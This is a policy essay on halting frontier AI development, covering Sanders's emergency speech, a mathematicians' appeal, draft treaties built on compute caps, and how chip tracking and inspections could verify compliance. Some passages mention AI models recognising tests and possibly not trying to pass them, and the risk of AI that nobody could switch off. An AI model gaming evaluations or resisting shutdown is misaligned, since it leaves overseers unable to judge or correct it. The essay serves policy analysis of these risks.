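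Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence so broadly that it might ban models already on sale. Legislators have a better chance of catching this kind of error if they have time for hearings.

### What changes in an emergency

In an earlier Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders complained that AI was "getting far too little discussion" in Congress and the media. By late 2026, people were discussing it constantly. Politicians can talk about a danger for years without giving anything up, but treating it as an emergency means, at a minimum, setting a deadline for a decision and putting off other business. After Anthropic's staff issued warnings in September, the journalist Jim VandeHei said that Congress should "clear everything else" to understand what they were seeing, but predicted that it would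 not.

Emergencies also give officials more power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the US president can declare an emergency and then use special powers that Congress has included in other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted well over a hundred of these powers, such as blocking foreign financial transactions and redirecting military construction money. Congress wrote none of them with AI training in mind, so a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to interpret an existing law broadly or ask Congress for a new one.

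Funding is simpler, because Congress can approve it without an emergency declaration. The money could pay for inspectors, safety research or the verification tools that the companies' employees asked for in July.

The most important change a halt would make is to the burden of proof. Normally a company may build what it likes unless a government can show that the product is dangerous. The October 2025 superintelligence letter would reverse this with a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety (Euronews, 2025). Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a data centre bill in March that works the same way. Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the bill would stop construction immediately, until the country has strong safeguards. The reversal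 makes sense if nobody can see the danger point in advance, because a government that waits for proof may get it only after the harm is done.

### Sanders's declaration

On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He accepted that people would call him an alarmist and that experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

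Sanders supported this with two comparisons. He said the government would investigate the manufacturer of a toy that killed or injured children, and any state would close a restaurant that made its customers ill. In both cases the government acts after someone has been hurt, so neither comparison supports acting before there is proof. Medicines would have been a better comparison, because a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Tegmark had made that comparison at the Capitol in April.

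Sanders also relied on experts. Curi (2026), who saw the speech in advance, lists Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Elon Musk and "more than 1,000 scientists" in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, linking the last of these to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. These experts fear that people could lose control of AI, but Amodei rejects a halt and the letter did not ask for one.

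In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency, and compares Sanders's speech to loudly declaring bankruptcy in a crowded office. The speech changed no law, and no vote followed it. Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

The objection is correct, but it barely weakens the argument. Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law, which it can do without a formal declaration, and one would not have given him the ban he wanted. The lack of a declaration does show that the United States was not yet treating AI as an emergency in practice, since officials had no new deadline, powers or money.

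A symbolic declaration sometimes comes shortly before real action. British MPs declared a climate emergency in May 2019, with no legal effect, and the next month Parliament made reaching net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. The government's climate advisers had recommended that target separately, so the declaration may have contributed little.

Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when its chances will be better. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so they will decide which bills get a vote, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which can hold hearings. Trump could still veto the bill.

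### The mathematicians' appeal to the Royal Society

Forty-two mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked for a declaration before Sanders did. They wrote to the society's president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September (*Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). They wanted the society to publicly call the situation an emergency and to use its authority to persuade the government and the media, according to a Ukrainian summary of the appeal (Коваленко, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, 2026).

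In a passage quoted in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026), the mathematicians wrote that they had seen the leading models go in three months from roughly "the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. One of their examples was an OpenAI model's result related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. They thought AI could soon surpass people at mathematics, and that similar progress in cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons would be dangerous. They warned that if society waited until the danger was obvious to everyone, it would be too late to respond.

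Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained the appeal in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He wrote that people often ask whether the alarm is just hype from AI companies, but that mathematicians can judge the speed of progress independently. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

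The appeal is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at mathematics, but weaker evidence of danger, because mathematicians have no special expertise in controlling AI. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since computers can check many of the answers. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for cyberattacks, whose success is also easy to check, but less so for biological weapons, which would need slow laboratory work.

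Other mathematicians had given governments almost the opposite advice in June. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that more than 150 professors told governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities and warned that developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to exaggerate. Their point about incentives is still sound, but most of the progress that alarmed the fellows came after the June declaration, and the fellows were reporting what they had seen in their own field.

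About 500 more mathematicians later endorsed the appeal. On 29 October the society hosted a conference on mathematics in the age of AI, which Green helped to convene. About 300 people attended in person and 700 online. Luckhurst doubts that a conference was what the signatories wanted. The society had little else to act on, because the letter contained neither a plan for regulating AI nor a request for a moratorium.

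### Objections

A halt would be a drastic step based on forecasts that could easily be wrong. The AI Futures Project changed its expected date by more than a year in a single update, and the date could move back again. Supporters of a halt can answer that the uncertainty supports their case, because the date might also be earlier than expected. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether governments should halt AI now or only build the means to halt it later, which would cost far less.

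The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes strict regulation of technology, argued well before the current debate that too much caution about AI would sacrifice its benefits. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that policymakers who apply the rule "better safe than sorry" to AI will hold back innovation, economic growth and social progress. They would rather let people develop the technology and deal with particular problems as they arise.

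Sanders used almost the same phrase as a reason to act. He and the think tank disagree mainly about whether the harm would be permanent. Dealing with problems as they arise works well for biased hiring software, which a company can correct, but would not work for an AI system that nobody could switch off. Most supporters of a halt would also keep today's AI in use, so people would lose only the benefits of more powerful models.

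Those benefits could still be enormous. About 60 million people die every year, and if Amodei is right about curing diseases, many people would die during a long delay who could have been saved. A one-year halt that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent would still be worth it, because on average it would save more people than die in a year from all causes. A ten-year halt with the same effect might not be, and neither would a short one during which nobody made progress on safety.

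**Abuse of emergency powers.** Presidents have used emergencies to get around Congress. In 2019, after Congress refused to give Trump the full amount he wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency and took some of the money from military construction. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. An AI emergency could also give a government an excuse for the surveillance that David Sacks and Max Hodak fear.

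A president could even use emergency powers to speed up AI. In January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and said he would use it to get power plants built quickly for AI. Supporters of a halt therefore have reason to be wary of asking this president for a declaration. Sanders avoids much of the problem by asking Congress for a law. Legislators can limit the powers they grant, make them expire and let courts review them. Passing a law would be slower than issuing a presidential order, which is a drawback if the danger is as close as Sanders believes.

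Warnings about AI may lose credibility if the alarm proves early. Scientists have issued them for years. When the third IDAIS meeting ended in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported the scientists' warning that catastrophe could come any day. More than two years later, it has not come. The scientists described a possibility and did not predict a date, but many readers will not remember that.

A successful halt would make this worse, because the disaster would never happen and people could conclude that there had been nothing to worry about. Many drew that conclusion about the millennium bug after programmers spent years fixing it.

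Some warnings are also easier to disprove than others. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A campaign that relied on that date, or on the forecast for 2027, would lose credibility if the date passed without a catastrophe, even if the danger was still growing. Sanders took a similar risk in December when he suggested that recent outages at banks and airlines might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. The Trump administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks, and if it is right, his opponents will quote that part of the speech. The UK institute's findings would be safer evidence for him to use because they don't depend on what caused the outages.

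## What a treaty would prohibit

Several groups have drafted rules for what companies could no longer do if governments halted frontier AI. Most of the drafts would limit training compute, because officials can check compute before a model exists. They differ on whether today's models would stay legal, who could change the limit and how the halt would end.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was an early, short attempt built around two thresholds. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much longer, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They presented it at a conference in 2026 as an example of how the prohibition in the superintelligence letter could work in practice. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky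 and Nate Soares. It has the same compute thresholds as the agreement by Scher and colleagues but shares power among more countries.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, set out a conditional treaty in TIME in late 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed it further. Krueger offers no treaty text, but his essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) recommends getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

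| Design | What it limits | Thresholds | What stays allowed | Who can change the limits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Building, possessing and using large models | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | Models below 10²⁴, if regulated | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely |
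| Scher and colleagues | New training; research on better methods and chips | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models; approval needed above 10²² | Existing models, small training runs, approved exceptions | The United States and China, by consensus | No date; when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same, with a wider research ban | The same | The same | A majority of a 15-member council | No date |
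| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that public institutes judge too risky | The institutes would set one | Models that pass the institutes' checks | The institutes | When the institutes are satisfied, presumably |
| Krueger | AI chips, chip factories and large data centres | None | Consumer devices | Not specified | When people have answered the technical and social questions |

### What the thresholds would stop

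Engineers estimate training compute with a rule that researchers at OpenAI popularised in 2020:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

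Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the size of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about six times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the three drafts that set one. To stay under the limit, the developer could keep the 70 billion parameters and train on only 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep all the data and shrink the model to 11 billion parameters. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 500 times the limit. The 100,000-chip cluster that could train it in about 145 days would pass the limit in about seven hours.

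For newer designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should include only the parameters used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. Using all 671 billion would give an answer 18 times too high.

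A treaty also has to define an operation, since chips can calculate with numbers of different precision. Miotti counts operations in the 32-bit format. Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower its count by using many operations of lower precision.

National laws have set higher thresholds for milder requirements. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The 70-billion-parameter model would fall below both. Treaty proposals also differ. For example, the campaign group PauseAI would start regulating at 10²⁵, while a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory exceed 10²³ and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵.

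The disagreement is unsurprising, since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set the limit slightly below the compute used to train strong models in mid-2025, partly to leave room for better algorithms.

The drafts would treat existing models very differently. Miotti's would ban possessing or using any model above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. This was less drastic in 2023, when ChatGPT was around that limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded it, so a government that adopted the text unchanged today would have to shut down most leading AI products.

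Scher and colleagues would leave those models in use, partly because many developers have published their weights and nobody can withdraw them. But a company could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This limit would stop developers from turning the old models into much better ones.

Under the same agreement, anyone planning a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list and get permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Each country could therefore block the other's medium-sized projects. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, an international agency would review the plans, and the developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

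Both texts allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. This partly answers Amodei's complaint that a halt would delay cures, because a company could still train a large model to find drugs. The exceptions would not help if the cures depended on a more capable general-purpose model.

The thresholds also let the drafters avoid arguing about what superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. They therefore treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill relies much more on its definition.

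### How a fixed cap weakens

As a precedent for numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, whereas FLOP measure only the computation that goes into a model, not its resulting capability.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues rely on this figure. It comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, before post-training became so important, so the current rate could be quite different. If it is still right, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP grows weaker according to a simple formula:

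effective cap after t years = 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

After two years, developers could legally build a model that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the original limit. That is more than the 70-billion-parameter model needed. In a little under six years, they could match Grok 4.

The limits in the existing drafts are already out of date. Scher's team based its limit on the algorithms of August 2025. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at that limit in December 2026 would produce a model that would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. That is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, which Scher's team described as near the frontier. Miotti's cap is three years old and would now allow the equivalent of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so a cap meant to be strict would now permit models as good as GPT-4,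 which the signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted nobody to surpass.

Algorithmic progress can also be sudden. The architecture behind modern language models, the transformer, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold. A similar innovation could make a carefully chosen compute cap ineffective before officials noticed.

These thresholds also fail to limit how long a finished model may run. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable in August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by running. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. According to the draft's commentary, once AI can do much of the work of developing AI, governments will have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed now would probably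 need a clause on running models, or at least a plan for adding one quickly.

### Lowering the cap

Governments could keep a cap's effect constant by dividing the cap by three every year. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and to 10²² after a little over four. Sixteen H100 chips could then exceed the cap in about a week. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies as well as large data centres.

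If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the cap can therefore prolong a halt by some years, but it can't make one last for decades while research continues.

Governments would also have to agree on each reduction. Under Miotti's proposal, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to revise such thresholds as often as every two months. At a threefold yearly improvement, a cap loosens by about 20 per cent in two months, so frequent reviews would keep it much closer to its intended strength.

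Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues think this consensus rule protects the treaty against pressure to relax it. The rule would also let either country weaken the treaty by vetoing each reduction, because developers can train more capable AI under the same limit as algorithms improve.

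The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids this problem by giving no country a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the treaty's council with ten elected members. Ten members would make a quorum and a majority of those voting would decide, so six countries could be enough to change the limit. This would make it easier to keep the limit up to date, but six countries without a frontier AI company could also set the rules for those that have one, or vote to loosen them.

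### Restricting research

The other remedy is to slow down the discoveries that make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training across many places, or otherwise to evade the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
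- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

The If Anyone Builds It draft goes further and would cover any improvement in frontier models' abilities or in the efficiency of developing or using them, as well as all research into AI other than machine learning. Under that wording, the office could ban an engineer from making an existing chatbot cheaper to run.

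A narrower ban might not protect the cap. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency probably comes largely from many small improvements, few of which would meet the standard in Scher's text of "dramatically" reducing the necessary compute. If the office read the clause literally, much of the progress that weakens the cap could continue. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make training more efficient, which is closer to the wider version. It is hard to see how they could protect the cap while leaving most computer scientists alone.

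A narrow ban could apply mainly to the leading AI companies, which have about 5,000 technical staff by the drafters' estimates. A wide ban would restrict a whole academic field, whose top conferences have about 70,000 attendees by the same estimates.

People who value scientific freedom consider a government ban on publishing a mathematical method much more serious than a limit on the size of a machine. Mattila, who interviewed Krueger, objects to AI controls in general on similar grounds. He argues that AI systems are fundamentally code and information, so restricting them goes against the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of the First Amendment. He also thinks heavy regulation would slow innovation and concentrate power in the firms with the best political connections.

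A ban on publishing training methods would almost certainly end up in court in the United States, and both sides could cite existing law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government invoked the law to try to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. Until 1996, the government also restricted the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. That year, a federal judge in California ruled that computer source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

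A ban might also prohibit research that makes AI safer. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique also made chatbots far more useful, and an official who had to classify it in advance might well have banned it.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a treaty cannot work if research keeps making AI more capable. They also point out that biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed not to do some especially dangerous DNA experiments. However, the biologists wrote those rules themselves and could identify which experiments worried them. In AI, the worrying research includes much of the field's ordinary work.

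### Getting rid of the chips

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* attributes progress in AI to better chips, longer training runs on more chips, and better algorithms. Compute caps would limit the training runs, and research bans would restrict work on the algorithms. Krueger would focus mainly on removing the chips.

He told Mattila that the simplest course is to "get rid of all of the giant AI data centers", all recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for making them. People would keep their phones and laptops. In his essay, he presents this as a way to avoid choosing between letting AI spread freely, so that terrorists might use it to make biological weapons, and having the government spy on everything people do with computers. If nobody has the hardware to build dangerous AI, governments have less reason to watch what people do with software.

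The proposal needs no FLOP threshold, so officials would not have to guess how much training is dangerous. It would also make cheating slower. A country whose chips were only under supervision could seize them and start training at once, whereas rebuilding chips and factories after they were gone would take a decade or more, giving other countries plenty of time to respond.

Scher and colleagues considered this advantage but decided against destroying the chips, because they think governments can track them and because the chips are useful. Destroying the recent ones would end most of the AI services people use now. Krueger gave Democracy Now! a milder version, in which only some existing chips would go offline. This would preserve more of these services but also leave more hardware for a secret project.

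Ending chip production alone would work slowly. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the world's supply would shrink without confiscation, but companies could keep training new models in the meantime. A government that believes the danger is a year or two away would also have to take existing chips out of service. Scher's agreement contains a weaker measure that would let the council cap the number of new chips each year at about what is needed to replace old ones and allow some growth.

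A treaty that removed the chips would still need to restrict research. If algorithms kept improving, consumer devices could eventually do what now takes a data centre, and Krueger would face the choice about home computers that he hopes to avoid.

A less drastic option is to regulate chips without abolishing them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares one such plan to American rules on addictive medicines like Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that any control of chips leads to a police state. But it supports supervised production, as in Scher's agreement, more than it supports Krueger's position, because the drug rules allow factories to keep producing.

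### Testing for dangerous abilities

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A very large weather model might be harmless, while a smaller model trained with better methods might be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A limit based on abilities depends on testing a model that is already at least partly built. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

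Test results are also hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti argues, in their account, that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. He recommends designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people get further towards making a biological weapon.

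Such a trial would be much better evidence than a quiz, but it would be slow, and loss of control is harder to test this way than misuse. Righetti's reassurance about models that fail also assumes that they tried to pass, and a model that recognises the test may not try.

In *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first published in 2023, Miotti argues that these tests put the burden of proof on the wrong party. They let a company continue until someone shows that its model is dangerous, but he thinks the company should have to give positive evidence that the model is safe. He compares this requirement with the rules for nuclear power, where operators have to demonstrate safety in advance. But nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works and have records of how often its parts fail. Developers have nothing comparable for a model more capable than any they have built, so Miotti's requirement,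 like the Future of Life Institute's licences, could amount to a moratorium.

Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. Public institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold during training, with access to its internal workings. Small, harmless projects would avoid the paperwork, and the institutes could still approve a large model. However, the institutes would not examine dangerous models below the threshold, so they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

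### Halting now or waiting for an alarm

The conditional treaty would let companies continue developing AI until a public institute found that it was getting too close to loss of control. The Existential Risk Observatory argued in TIME in 2024 that all existing AI was far below that level, so a pause would sacrifice benefits for little gain. The article quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared worrying about extinction from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920".

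An immediate halt could be a serious mistake. If today's methods would never have produced an uncontrollable system, the world would have given up years of better medicine and economic growth for nothing. People might never find out, because they couldn't see what the next models would have done.

A conditional halt could come too late, because someone must first notice the danger, the institutes must agree on what it means, and governments must order companies to stop. The UK institute published its explanation of the July 2026 incident in October, about three months later. Yet the article in TIME acknowledges that after another breakthrough like the transformer, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI.

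Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a later halt harder to enforce. Companies will install more chips, and governments may build secret data centres. Above all, once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must control every copy of it instead of only stopping the training.

The institutes might also be reluctant to report an unacceptable risk. The article recommends them because, as public bodies, they are independent of the AI companies, but they are not independent of their governments. Scholefield and colleagues explain that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth. The American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's companies, knowing that a finding of unacceptable risk would stop their own side first.

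The conditional treaty could be much stricter in practice than its name suggests. The 2025 version requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so inconclusive evidence would not be enough. Since the UK institute believes that tests cannot certify safety, a cautious institute could stop every new model above the threshold. A more relaxed one might accept the absence of bad results as sufficient and never stop any. The evidence will usually be inconclusive, so the drafters would need to settle what happens in that case.

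The 2024 article suggests a numerical limit on risk. During the halt, developers could still train a general-purpose model if they showed that its risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, which the article gives as the level people accept for nuclear reactors. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is equivalent to about 1 per cent a year, or 500 times that limit. The estimate is not for a particular model, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a particular model's risk.

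The choice between the two triggers depends on how far people trust the institutes to detect danger in time. If the institutes could detect it a year in advance, waiting would be the better policy, since it would keep most of the benefits and most of the safety. The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging, because models increasingly recognise tests. This evidence supports setting up monitoring and enforcement now more strongly than it supports either trigger, since both kinds of treaty need governments to know where the chips are and to have the power to stop a training run.

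### Ending the halt

An international agency could lift Miotti's cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They expect this could take decades. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the limits.

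These conditions are understandably vague, since nobody knows what a solution to the alignment problem would look like. A council could judge the evidence when someone produced it. But under Scher's consensus rule, either the United States or China could block an end to the halt, even if most experts thought it was no longer necessary. Either country could also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

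AI could also improve very suddenly after a halt if countries had kept building better chips during it, because companies would then have far more computing power than before. Scher's restrictions on chip research and production would reduce this danger, as would raising the cap in small steps.

The AI Futures Project's plan instead sets an end date of 2040. Axios reported that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence for good, so they want to use the time to prepare. An end date would reassure people who fear a permanent halt, but the alignment problem might still be unsolved by then.

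## How compliance would be checked and enforced

Scher and colleagues would check that governments were keeping to the limits mainly by tracking chips from the factory to the data centre. Their rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which very few individuals own.

### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips, though it calls the figure speculative. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips also need. Inspectors would start at these plants and follow each chip through packaging, testing, sale and installation. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

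A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles similarly let American and Soviet inspectors check vehicles leaving each other's former missile plants. China now has its own emerging chip supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every covered cluster, move it to a declared facility, and register its location, the number and type of chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

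Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, while small clusters would move to monitored buildings and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Having the chips in fewer places would make them easier to watch and to disable if a government broke the rules.

Other governments would not take the register on trust. How well they could check it depends mainly on the size of the clusters, as estimates by Scher and colleagues show:

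| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | When it should be on the register | Best ways for other countries to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site inspections, whistleblowers |
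| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

The times assume that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic.

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that gives off a lot of heat and has substations and transmission lines that show up even on public satellite images. Inspectors might still have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. A site with a thousand chips would be harder to detect because it needs less than a megawatt, about as much as many ordinary commercial buildings.

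The table also shows that the 120-day deadline for governments to register everything may be too short, since Scher and colleagues expect the smallest covered clusters to take up to two years. They discuss setting later deadlines for smaller clusters, which could keep honest governments from being in breach but would also give dishonest ones more time to hide chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

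Companies could keep running existing models under this agreement, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. They could start with methods that already exist, such as cameras, people on site and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by looking at them.

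One way around this is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes part of the data, then the groups repeatedly exchange their changes to the model's weights. Running a finished model requires far less communication between groups. With slow connections, the chips could still answer users' questions but would be very inefficient at training a large model. Scher notes that researchers still have to work out how large the groups should be and whether the method would still work if techniques for decentralised training improved.

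Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on chips they trusted. If the operator had misreported 1 per cent of the work and inspectors reran 300 pieces, their chance of catching at least one false piece would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This would take much less computing than repeating everything, but it would show only whether the declared chips did the declared work. Inspectors would also need access to code and data that companies and armies want to keep secret.

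Ideally, the chips themselves would report their activity or block forbidden work. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because the government under inspection may own them and have experts who can tamper with them. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and wrote that they knew of no significant progress since. In a July 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues were hopeful that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but they also found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

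If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Governments could do this today, so they could verify a very strict halt sooner than one that let ChatGPT keep running, although the strict version would be much less popular.

Inspectors would have a harder job if a treaty also had to limit how existing models are run. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows whether this monitoring catches them all.

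Military and intelligence data centres pose a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks there and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Governments would probably insist on this, but their rivals would fear a secret state project more than any other kind of cheating.

### Intelligence, whistleblowers and researchers

Each government would also use its own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, which arms treaties call "national technical means". Governments would promise not to interfere with one another's intelligence-gathering or hide banned activity from it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has relied on satellite images and documents that governments gave it about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

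People working on a secret project could report violations that satellites cannot detect. The draft would prohibit anyone from punishing them for this, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them. Other countries would offer them and their families asylum. The nuclear inspection system has no such protection of its own. A large project would employ many people, any of whom might talk, but the protection would be weakest in secret government laboratories, where it mattered most. An engineer there would have to trust the promise of the government they were about to expose, or find a way to leave the country.

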